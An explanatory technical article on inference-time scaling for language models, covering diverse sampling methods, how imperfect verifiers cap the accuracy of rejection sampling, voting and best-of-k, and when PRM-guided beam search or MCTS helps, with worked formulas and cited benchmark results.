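With each method at its best setting, which is the fairest comparison, ODD leads by 5 points on GSM8K and 9 on HumanEval. Lamont and colleagues picked the best strength on the same problems they report, which favors ODD somewhat. But one fixed strength, 16, also beat ordinary sampling at every temperature on both benchmarks, though by only a point on GSM8K at temperature 1.5. ODD added 4% to 6% to the running time.

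On GSM8K, the higher coverage came with a lower pass@1, averaged over the 16 drafts. On HumanEval, moderate strengths raised pass@16 without lowering pass@1. ODD leaves the first draft as ordinary sampling would have produced it, so the drop in pass@1 comes entirely from the later drafts and doesn't affect a user who reads only the first.

With many more attempts, ODD's advantage remained only on HumanEval. Using 640 attempts per problem, spread across all five temperatures, ODD at strength 16 solved 129 of the 164 programming problems and ordinary sampling solved 110. On GSM8K, ordinary sampling solved 198 of the 200 problems, and ODD solved between 192 and 197, depending on its strength. Lamont and colleagues suggest that some of ordinary sampling's successes on GSM8K were lucky guesses.

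Pushing drafts apart can also lower pass@16. The researchers tried another method in which all 16 drafts repel one another at once. At temperature 1 and a repulsion strength of 64, its pass@16 was 66.8% on GSM8K and 18.7% on HumanEval, far below ordinary sampling. They suspect that joint repulsion drives good drafts away from good answers to make room for the others.

### Selecting a varied set

A program can instead draw a large pool of ordinary samples and keep a varied subset. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) does this with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours sets of dissimilar items. The method is called PoolDPP. It represents each candidate as an arrow whose direction encodes its meaning, taken from a text embedding, and whose squared length κ encodes its quality. The probability of choosing a set is proportional to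 the squared volume that its arrows span. For two candidates whose directions have cosine c, this is

$$\kappa_1\kappa_2(1-c^2).$$

If all candidates have equal quality, a pair with cosine similarity 0.3 is about nine times as likely to be chosen as a pair of near-copies with similarity 0.95.

The quality κ is the model's probability for the whole text, raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. As in power sampling, the temperature acts on complete answers instead of single tokens. At a very high T, all candidates have almost the same quality, so the method selects for diversity alone.

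The researchers selected ten solutions per GSM8K problem from pools generated by Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Ordinary sampling at its best temperature, 1.2, had a pass@10 of 0.925, and 68.2% of its solutions were correct. Selecting almost purely for diversity produced a much more varied set, but only 50.2% of the solutions were correct, and pass@10 was slightly lower at 0.915.

A likely reason is that correct solutions to a school problem resemble one another, while wrong ones can differ in many ways. Selecting unusual candidates would then favor mistakes. PoolDPP also cannot return anything outside its pool. If an automatic checker is available and takes little compute, checking the whole pool makes more sense than discarding most of it first.

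Selecting for diversity did help on Ambrosia, a different kind of task made up of ambiguous requests for database queries, each with up to three valid readings. For example, "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office" can refer to where the managers work or where the employees do. With three queries per request, PoolDPP covered more of the valid readings than ordinary sampling. The gains from ordinary sampling stalled at high temperatures because many queries no longer ran. PoolDPP still had to give quality some weight, because when the researchers made it nearly irrelevant, the share of correct queries fell before coverage of the readings improved.

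### Useful variety and plain error

Coverage can rise when diversity falls. LLaDA's pass@16 on HumanEval with ordinary sampling fell from 41.8% to 7.7% when the temperature rose from 1.5 to 2, because a program has to be right in every token to run. At temperature 2, ODD raised pass@16 to 40.2%, although at such high temperatures it tended to produce less diverse outputs than ordinary sampling. ODD gives less weight to low-confidence drafts, which seems to have steered the model back towards working code.

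Variety increases coverage when it comes at a point where the model has several plausible options and the most probable one is wrong, but not when it only produces different wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues varied the first token, which targets such a point directly. Sampling with temperature also adds variety at these points, but it adds randomness to every routine token too, so the loss of accuracy grows with the length of the answer and with how strictly the task penalizes small mistakes.

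Greedy decoding or a low temperature is usually best for a single answer, provided the model does not fall into loops. With k answers and a reliable checker, the first step should be to tune one temperature for that k, since this adds no computation at inference. The gain from a method such as ODD should then be measured against that tuned setting, because almost any source of variety can look useful when compared with a poorly chosen temperature.

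## Choosing one answer from many: rejection sampling, voting and imperfect verifiers

A user who draws many samples usually has to submit one of them, so high coverage helps only if the user can identify a correct one. A perfect verifier would make this easy, but real verifiers accept some wrong answers, so single-sample accuracy limits how accurate the submitted answer can be, no matter how many samples the user draws.

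### Three selection procedures

Majority voting picks the most common answer and best-of-k picks the highest-scoring one, both after drawing all their samples. Rejection sampling instead draws candidates one at a time and submits the first that the verifier accepts. If none of N candidates passes, it submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

Voting needs no verifier, but it works only when separate attempts can give exactly the same answer, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice options better than programs or proofs. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a strong verifier can find a correct answer that is too rare to win a vote. Verifiers can also score unfinished solutions, as they do in tree search.

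For each of these procedures, the probability of success is coverage, the probability that at least one candidate is correct, multiplied by the probability that the procedure then chooses a correct one. Coverage depends only on p and the number of samples. The probability of choosing correctly also depends on the wrong answers and how the procedure treats them.

### The ceiling on verified success

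Suppose that on a given problem the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. A sample is then both correct and accepted with probability $a=tp$. The verifier accepts a sample with total probability $s=a+f(1-p)$.

Rejection sampling succeeds at draw n if the verifier rejects the first n − 1 candidates and the next one is correct and passes. This has probability $(1-s)^{n-1}a$. Adding up these probabilities over N draws gives a geometric series, whose sum is the verified success:

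$$S_N=\sum_{n=1}^{N}(1-s)^{n-1}a=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves this formula for a system that picks at random among all accepted candidates. Taking the first accepted candidate has the same success rate because every accepted candidate is equally likely to have come first.

The term in brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts anything at all, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It doesn't depend on N, so it is the ceiling on verified success. Its meaning is easier to see in terms of odds:

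$$\frac{a/s}{1-a/s}=\frac{t}{f}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a verifier accepts correct samples with probability t and incorrect ones with probability f, then acceptance multiplies the odds that a sample is correct by t/f. Drawing more samples doesn't change the original odds or the multiplier. With t = 1 and f = 0.05, the multiplier is 20, which raises a 0.3 probability of being correct to 0.90, but a 0.01 probability to only 0.17.

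Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive the same limit differently. Rearranging their result shows that the limit exceeds p by $p(1-p)(t-f)/s$. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often therefore doesn't improve accuracy, however many samples it checks. They also show that rejection sampling without a limit on attempts needs 1/s draws on average.

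False rejections do less damage than false acceptances. If f is 0, the ceiling is 1 for any t above 0, and a low t only increases the number of samples needed. If f is above 0, the ceiling depends on the ratio f/t, so halving t lowers it as much as doubling f.

### Which model wins with an imperfect verifier

In the earlier example of why the two scores diverge, model A solves half its problems with p = 0.9 and the other half with p = 0.01, while model B solves every problem with p = 0.3. The table shows their verified success with unlimited samples and a verifier that accepts every correct answer (t = 1).

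| Wrong answers accepted, f | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.751 | 0.977 |
| 0.05 | 0.581 | 0.896 |
| 0.20 | 0.513 | 0.682 |
| 0.45 | 0.487 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.300 |

B's broader coverage helps when the verifier is good, and at f = 0.05 B leads by about 0.90 to 0.58. The models tie near f = 0.45. At f = 1 the verifier accepts everything, so the system submits its first sample. Its accuracy is therefore pass@1, where A wins.

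On Model A's hard problems, taking more samples raises one factor and lowers the other. At f = 0.05, 16 samples include a correct answer with probability 0.15, and the procedure chooses a correct one in 71% of those cases. With unlimited samples, the samples are certain to include a correct answer, but the chance of choosing one drops to 17%. Each additional sample may be correct, but it is more likely to be a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

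The ceiling matters even more for the problems that account for most of the coverage losses in the reinforcement learning experiments, where k was in the hundreds. A problem with p = 0.002 contributes 0.40 to pass@256, but with f = 0.05 it can contribute at most 0.04 to verified success. A verifier that accepts every correct answer would have to reject all but about one in 4,500 wrong answers to raise that ceiling to 0.9. A proof checker can be that strict, but a language model judge usually cannot.

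### Rising coverage, flat selection

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Language Monkeys* how large the gap between coverage and selection can be. They drew 10,000 solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000.

They also tried three ways of choosing an answer: majority voting, best-of-k with a reward model (a network trained to score responses), and a vote weighted by those scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. Over the range where coverage rose by more than 15 points, the most improved method went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

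Some of the extra coverage may have come from lucky guesses, which no verifier could have recognized as correct by checking their reasoning. To test for this, Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers. The reasoning was sound in more than 90% of them, and in 11 of the 15 from problems the model rarely solved. A better verifier could therefore have used evidence that the reward model missed, at least on GSM8K, where the problems are easier.

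For code, Brown and colleagues used tests to check the candidates. With 250 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 56% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, up from 15.9% with one attempt. A problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests, which a developer facing a new bug may not have.

The tests had flaws. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, running the tests twice on the same candidate could give different results. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 35 of the 122 problems that came with Python solutions had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed the tests. Some of those problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one.

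### Programs that pass the tests but are wrong

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often a program that passes a verifier's tests is wrong. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as verifiers, then ran the passing programs through HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which contain many more tests, and counted a program as correct if it also passed those.

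One HumanEval task requires a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which used only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones. Other false positives crashed on an empty list or ran too slowly on long inputs.

Among programs that passed the original tests, weaker models had a larger share that were wrong. For several of these models, the share was so high that unlimited resampling with those tests could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model compared. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

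Iyengar describes a result in 17 models as a replication of this finding, although it seems to point the other way. With the same tests, f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues instead report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, so both results can be true. For example, a weak model might have p = 0.10 and f = 0.015, and a strong one p = 0.85 and f = 0.31. The strong model's wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass, probably because they fail only in unusual cases, but it writes so few of them that its ceiling is 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the weak model.

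### When more attempts do harm

On any single problem, $S_N$ never falls as N grows, because the formula counts a wrong submission as no worse than submitting nothing. In practice, a hidden bug can do far more harm than a missing answer.

Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct submission a reward of 1 and each wrong one a penalty, then measured the average reward for up to 200 attempts on HumanEval. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most 5 for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even though they subtracted nothing for computation. With a large enough penalty, the best choice was not to attempt the problem.

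Models A and B show why. With a penalty of 4, submitting accepted answers raises the average reward only on problems where more than 80% of them are correct. At f = 0.05, model B exceeds 80% on every problem, so its average reward rises with more attempts, from 0.16 with one to 0.48 with no limit. Model A falls far below 80% on its hard problems, and its average reward drops from 0.35 with one attempt to 0.30 with up to two and −1.09 with no limit. A second attempt adds little on the easy problems, which model A usually solves on the first, and on the hard ones it mostly adds another chance to accept a wrong answer.

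The number of attempts before acceptance is therefore evidence about whether the answer is correct. When model A's first attempt passes, the answer is wrong 6% of the time. This rises to 33% when the second attempt is the first to pass, and to 72% when the third is. The rate rises because repeated failure suggests that the problem is one of the hard ones, even though the verifier's accuracy is unchanged. For model B, the rate stays at 10% because all its problems are equally difficult.

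*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. The proof assumes that f is the same for all problems and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. Under these assumptions, if exactly one of N attempts passes, the expected probability that the passing attempt is a false positive rises with N.

They tested the prediction using up to eight answers from Qwen3-8B for each mathematics problem. The verifier compared only the final answer with the reference. Three mathematicians then read 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group a solution came from.

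| First success among | Accepted solutions judged false |
|---|---|
| Attempts 1–2 | 28% |
| Attempts 3–4 | 35% |
| Attempts 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the one between 28% and 49% is clear. The rates are high partly because the mathematicians also rejected correct final answers that rested on unsound reasoning. Those answers would still be useful to someone who needs only the number, but Rao and colleagues were collecting solutions to train a model, which would learn the bad reasoning too.

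### Asking more judges

When no tests or proof checker exist, other language models often judge the answers. A majority vote of several judges should average out their mistakes, but only if they make different ones.

Suppose 60% of wrong answers are convincing enough to fool a judge 75% of the time, and the other 40% fool a judge only 5% of the time. A single judge then accepts 47% of wrong answers overall. A majority vote of a very large panel accepts all the convincing ones and none of the others, which raises the rate to 60%. If the panel and the single judge both accept correct answers at the same rate, t = 0.9, the ceiling at p = 0.4 falls from 0.56 with the single judge to 0.50 with the panel.

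The ceiling depends on f/t, so adding judges lowers it exactly when f rises by a larger factor than t. Iyengar tested this with verdicts from eight judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, comparing one randomly chosen judge per answer with a majority vote of nine such calls. On MATH-500, the extra calls multiplied the acceptance rate by 1.05 for wrong answers and by 1.03 for correct ones. Verified success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. About a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so extra calls mostly repeated the same mistakes.

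Extra calls did help on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They multiplied the acceptance rate by 0.75 for wrong answers and by 1.07 for correct ones, and verified success rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples and 4.8 points with 64. With one average t and one average f for all questions, the formula predicted a gain of 10.0 points with 64 samples. The judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty, so the formula has to be applied to each question separately before averaging.

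Different generators also share weaknesses. On MATH, the per-problem success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Dividing the samples between the two models raised coverage by 1.6 points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures were independent. A second model adds useful diversity only if it solves problems that the first one tends to fail.

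### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-k needs no acceptance threshold, but its success rate has a different ceiling. As k grows, the selected answer comes from the very top of the score range, and Iyengar proves that the success rate converges to the fraction of the highest-scoring answers that are correct.

Because of this, drawing more samples can be harmful even when wrong answers aren't penalized. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.3 and the verifier gives each answer one of three scores.

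| Score | Correct answers, share of all samples | Wrong answers, share of all samples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6% | 60% |
| High | 24% | 8% |
| Top | 0% | 2% |

The verifier is good overall, since three quarters of the answers with a high score are correct. But 2% of samples contain an error to which it gives a top score. Best-of-k succeeds with probability 0.57 for 4 samples and 0.61 for 8, then drops to 0.54 for 16 and 0.10 for 100, because a larger set is more likely to contain one of those errors.

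Iyengar's measurements show that the same scoring method can work well on one task and poorly on another. Weaver, which combines the scores of many weaker verifiers, selected a correct answer for 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, its rate was about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

Iyengar studied a software agent, a model that edits a code repository over many steps, using 22 attempts on each of 492 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of GitHub issues. A language model served as the verifier, estimating the probability that each patch was correct. With a single attempt, submitting only patches rated above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. This is consistent with the formula, in which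 verified success at N = 1 is tp, which cannot exceed p. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-rated patch did better than using any fixed threshold.

In Iyengar's tests, using a small set of labelled problems to choose the number of samples, the models and the amount of checking came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

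### Coverage and recognition

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* that coverage does not imply identifiability, the ability to tell a correct candidate from the others. In their construction, a model picks uniformly among M options, all correct except one, and nothing indicates which one is wrong. When M is large, almost every sample is correct, but drawing more samples does not help a selector tell a correct option from the wrong one.

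A random choice would still do well there, but not if only one of the M options is correct. Coverage then approaches 1 with enough samples, while a selector with no further information is right only once in M times. To do better, the selector needs information from another source, such as running the code, checking the proof or knowing more about the problem.

A judge only slightly better than chance can reliably pick the correct candidate if it votes enough times. Suppose a judge shown one correct and one wrong candidate prefers the correct one with probability 1/2 + σ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority of r independent votes picks the wrong one with probability at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$. For σ = 0.1, 150 votes bring this below 5%. The bound requires the judge to have this advantage on every such pair. A judge with a small average advantage may be consistently wrong about some pairs,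 and more votes would then reinforce the mistake, as with the convincing answers on MATH-500.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also tested selection on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 nano wrote eight patches for each problem. Judging models first filtered out patches that looked wrong and then compared the rest in pairs.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One patch | 67.0% |
| Selected from eight patches | 76.4% |
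| At least one of eight correct | 79.0% |

The selector captured 78% of the possible gain, far more than the methods Brown and colleagues tried on MATH in 2024. In 89% of the remaining failures, none of the eight patches was correct, so a better selector could not have helped. Eight more patches per problem raised coverage only to 79.2%.

The clearest evidence that the judge's information matters comes from a second experiment, which kept the candidates fixed. Coverage was 79.2% for patches written by Qwen3.6-27B. Giving the judge access to the code repository raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of problems solved from 67.0% to 69.6%. Even with that access, the selector captured only 40% of the possible gain.

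How judges evaluate solutions also matters. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested judges that rated each solution separately against judges that compared solutions in pairs. As the number of candidates grew from two to eight, the share of problems with a tie for the top rating rose from 56% to 93%, so separate ratings captured less and less of the possible gain. Pairwise comparison kept capturing 77% to 80% of it.

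### When voting works

Majority voting is simple and can work well, though its only signal is agreement between samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result in which 40 votes raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The guide adds that accuracy keeps rising with more votes, but this is true only on problems where the right answer is the most common one.

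In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is correct the modal ceiling. Voting approaches this ceiling within a few dozen samples, while coverage can keep rising. On the other problems, extra votes only make a wrong answer more likely to win.

Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall as the number of votes grows. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability 0.85 on the easy half of the problems and 0.45 on the hard half. Average accuracy is 0.65 with one vote and 0.69 with five, because accuracy on the easy problems rises quickly. It falls to 0.58 with 101 votes and approaches 0.50 with more, as the wrong answer wins on nearly all the hard problems.

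*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote over 64 samples with a single sample on the hardest part of GPQA. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for another. Average accuracy can still rise when voting hurts most problems. For example, if voting takes accuracy from 0.2 to 0 on 60% of problems and from 0.6 to 1 on the other 40%, the average rises from 0.36 to 0.40. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also found that voting helped on easy questions and had no effect or did harm on hard ones.

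Voting works better when the wrong answers are diverse, as model B showed earlier. With many samples, a right answer with probability 0.3 loses to a wrong one with probability 0.4, but it wins if the model's errors are spread over several answers that each have a probability below 0.3.

Training a model to reason may reduce this kind of diversity. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without written reasoning. This kept the weights the same, so any difference had to come from the reasoning itself. For each problem, Althoubi computed the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers were identical. If a wrong answer a occurs $n_a$ times among n wrong samples, this is

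$$\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, if four of six wrong samples agree and the other two each give a different answer, the result is 12/30, or 0.4.

With reasoning turned on, this probability rose for both models on all five benchmarks. For the smaller model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Many of the individual differences were within the margin of error, but all ten were increases, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The probability also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

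When a reasoning model was wrong, its samples were more likely to agree on the mistake, which should make voting less useful. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one removed about a quarter of the errors both with and without reasoning, so reasoning did not make voting worse overall.

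A vote can also give some samples more weight than others. With many samples, a weighted vote picks the answer with the largest product of probability and average weight. If the weights are verifier scores that average 0.8 for the right answer and 0.5 for the popular wrong one, the products in the example above are 0.24 and 0.20, so the right answer wins. On the 2024 AIME, *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) found that votes weighted by a trained verifier beat both plain voting and best-of-k with eight or more samples.

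Weighting votes by the model's own confidence helped much less. Althoubi compared seven such methods across eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correcting for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Confidence also didn't reliably indicate correctness. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, final answers with higher probability tended to be correct when reasoning was off but wrong when it was on.

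## Tree search: how wide and how deep

Voting and best-of-k compare complete answers, while tree search checks unfinished solutions, discards the ones that look bad and continues the rest. The possible solutions form a tree whose root is the question. Each branch adds one step, such as a line of a proof or a paragraph of reasoning, and a complete solution is a path from the root to a leaf.

### What a step checker adds

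Suppose a problem takes five steps, the model gets each step right with probability 0.3, and one wrong step ruins the solution. A complete answer is correct with probability 0.0024. Sampling 16 answers takes 80 steps and produces at least one correct answer with probability 0.04. A search with a perfect step checker could instead sample 16 versions of the first step, keep a correct one, sample 16 versions of the second step, and so on. This also takes 80 steps, but it succeeds with probability $(1-0.7^{16})^5$, or 0.98.

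The gain depends heavily on the checker's accuracy. If the checker picks a correct step 90% of the time when one is available, success falls to 0.58. At 50%, success falls to 0.03, which is below the coverage of the 16 whole answers.

The usual checker is a process reward model (PRM), a network that scores each step of a solution. Its training labels can come from people who mark steps as right or wrong, or from a program that completes the solution many times from a given step and records how often it reaches the right answer. The program's labels measure how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used the program's labels to train a PRM for a PaLM 2 model. They had first tried a PRM trained on human labels of GPT-4's solutions, but its errors were easy to exploit,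 even with best-of-k.

### Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called the beam. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, used a beam of four:

1. The language model samples six possible next steps for each partial solution.
2. The PRM scores the 24 extended solutions.
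3. The program keeps the four with the highest scores and discards the others.
4. The process repeats until the solutions are complete.

Beam search never returns to a solution it has discarded. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps the whole tree and can return to a neglected branch. Each round has four phases:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program follows promising branches until it reaches the edge of the tree built so far.
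2. **Expansion.** The model samples possible next steps from there.
3. **Rollout.** The model continues from a new step to a complete solution.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program scores the complete solution and updates the average score and visit count of every step on the path.

The selection phase has to balance branches with good scores against branches it has barely tried. A common rule picks the branch with the highest value of

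$$\text{average score}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where n is the number of visits to the branch and N the number of visits to the point it starts from. After 12 visits, a branch with an average of 0.6 over ten of them has a value of 1.10, and one with an average of 0.5 over the other two has a value of 1.61. The search therefore tries the less familiar branch next.

Both methods can choose only among steps that the model samples, so the model's probabilities determine how widely the tree branches. If the model gives one next step a probability of 0.9, there is a 53% chance that all six samples are that step. A correct step with probability 0.02 appears among the six only 11% of the time. A better scorer does not help if the correct step was not sampled, and a large beam may hold several copies of one idea.

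### The depth problem

A more diverse model branches more widely, but this makes long solutions harder to find. Chen, Raventós and colleagues describe this problem for proofs. If a model spreads its probability evenly over $b$ options at each of $d$ steps, any particular path has probability $b^{-d}$. The table shows the chance that 4,096 independent attempts find a particular proof, if each of its steps is among the $b$ options.

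| Steps in the proof | b = 4 | b = 8 | b = 16 | b = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 63% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 63% | 1.6% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |

The narrowest tree looks best in every row of the table only because the tree is assumed to contain the proof. Suppose instead that the right step is among the model's top 4 options with probability 0.7, its top 8 with probability 0.85 and its top 16 with probability 0.95, independently at each step. The best of these widths then depends on the length of the proof. A two-step proof is easiest to find at b = 16, where the overall chance of success is 90%. For a four-step proof, the chance is 24% at b = 4, 33% at b = 8 and 5% at b = 16. A six-step proof is easiest to find at b = 4, where the chance is 7%.

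### Training provers for different widths

Chen, Raventós and colleagues tested this idea with Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on proofs from Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib. At each step, the model reads what remains to be proved and writes a tactic, a command that advances the proof. If the tactic is valid, Lean returns the new state of the proof. Otherwise, Lean rejects it and the attempt ends. The researchers sampled about 4,000 separate attempts per theorem rather than using beam search or MCTS, so the tree consists only of the choices the model might make.

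Direct Coverage Optimization is a loss function that trains a model to succeed in at least one of many attempts. Applying it first to the probability of a whole proof raised the success rate on MiniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems, from 37.4% to 38.7%.

They then applied the loss to each tactic separately, replacing the number of attempts with a setting called $N_{\text{eff}}$. Training has less and less effect on a tactic as its probability rises above about $1/N_{\text{eff}}$. At $N_{\text{eff}}=8$, the factor that multiplies the standard gradient is 0.60 for a tactic with probability 1/8 and 0.03 for one with probability 1/2. The setting therefore controls roughly how many tactics the model considers at each step.

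| Training | Mathlib | MiniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ($N_{\text{eff}}=1$) | 55.6% | 37.4% |
| $N_{\text{eff}}=4$ | 56.4% | 39.0% |
| $N_{\text{eff}}=8$ | 56.1% | 39.5% |
| $N_{\text{eff}}=16$ | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| $N_{\text{eff}}=32$ | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| All five models together | 62.2% | 43.6% |
| Standard, five times the attempts | 57.0% | 39.5% |

The five settings differ by less than a percentage point on Mathlib and by 2.5 points on MiniF2F. Combining the five models helped more. With the same total number of attempts as the standard model, their combined proof rate was 5.2 points higher on Mathlib and 4.1 points higher on MiniF2F.

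This is consistent with narrow models finding long proofs and wide models finding short ones with unusual steps. However, five separately trained models would probably differ in what they can prove even with the same width. Comparing them with five standard models from different training runs would show how much of the gain comes from varying the width.

### When a wider beam hurts

A beam search that samples more candidates is more likely to include a good step, but also more likely to include a bad step with a high score. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate when this becomes a problem. They assume a pool of n candidates with one correct step, whose true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The scorer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every score. The highest of the n − 1 wrong scores then exceeds the wrong steps' true quality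 by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. Setting this equal to Δ gives a maximum useful pool of

$$\hat n=1+e^{\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

In the experiments, each of k partial solutions gets k continuations, so the pool has n = k² candidates. A scorer with Δ/σ = 1 supports a pool of at most 2 candidates, which limits the beam to one, so there is no search. The limit rises to 16 candidates at Δ/σ = 2.33, enough for a beam of four, and to 91 at Δ/σ = 3, enough for a beam of nine.

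They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. The two scorers were the model's own perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability, and a PRM. The table shows accuracy with a single sample and the change with a beam of four.

| Model | Single sample | Change with PRM | Change with perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | +3.4 | about 0 |
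| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | +6.2 | −5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | +8.9 | −3.9 |

The scorer clearly matters, but the formula does not fully explain the losses. It gives the point beyond which the best wrong score is expected to exceed the correct one, but selection can still beat chance there. With Δ/σ = 1 and 16 candidates, the highest-scoring candidate is correct 26% of the time under the same assumptions, compared with 6% for a random pick. The formula also makes large pools look worse than they are because it assumes only one correct candidate, whatever the pool size. If the number of correct candidates grew with the pool, this kind of noise would never make a larger pool harmful. The drops for Llama and Mistral suggest a different fault, such as perplexity favouring fluent but wrong steps.

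The largest beam width tested was four, partly because a run on one subject at that width took about a week on a single GPU. The experiment therefore does not show where a PRM-guided beam becomes too wide.

### Search compared with whole answers

Tree search may not be worthwhile even with a PRM made for the model. Cinquin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with its matching PRM on 23 mathematics benchmarks.

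| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8, by score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, four partial solutions | 71.9% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 correct | 79.8% |

Beam search and MCTS generated far more tokens than best-of-8 and were no more accurate. The small differences in accuracy among the three are not statistically significant. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution and stops at the first complete one, did much worse.

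The 7-point gap between best-of-8 and coverage shows that the model often found a correct answer that the PRM did not rank first. The PRM was even less reliable on unfinished solutions. Its score correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search depends on the early scores, while best-of-8 in this version uses only the last one. MCTS also used only the scores of complete solutions, which may explain why it had the best average rank among the tree methods.

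This result is weak evidence about tree search with models trained to reason at length, because the model tested here writes fairly short solutions. Models trained to reason at length already try and abandon approaches within one text, so a step scorer would have to distinguish a useful false start from a fatal error.

### Matching the search to the problem

Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that the best method depends on how hard a problem is for the model. They drew 2,048 samples for each of 500 MATH problems, sorted the problems into five groups by pass@1, and compared best-of-k, beam search and lookahead search. Princeton course slides describe lookahead search as beam search that continues each candidate for a few more steps and uses the PRM's score at the end.

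Lecture slides from Georgia Tech summarize the results. Beam search was best with a small budget, but best-of-k did about as well with a large one. On easy problems, beam search showed signs of exploiting the PRM's errors. It beat best-of-k on medium and hard problems, and no method did well on the hardest. Lookahead search generally did worse because its extra steps used much of the budget.

This pattern makes sense because most whole answers to an easy problem are already correct, so search has little to add, and a bad score can still lead it to a wrong answer. On a harder problem, correct steps are common enough to find but rarely occur together in one answer. On the hardest problems, the model almost never samples the step it needs.

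Choosing the best method for each difficulty group nearly matched best-of-k while using as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the 2,048 samples used to measure difficulty, which could easily take more computation than the search. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with less computation.

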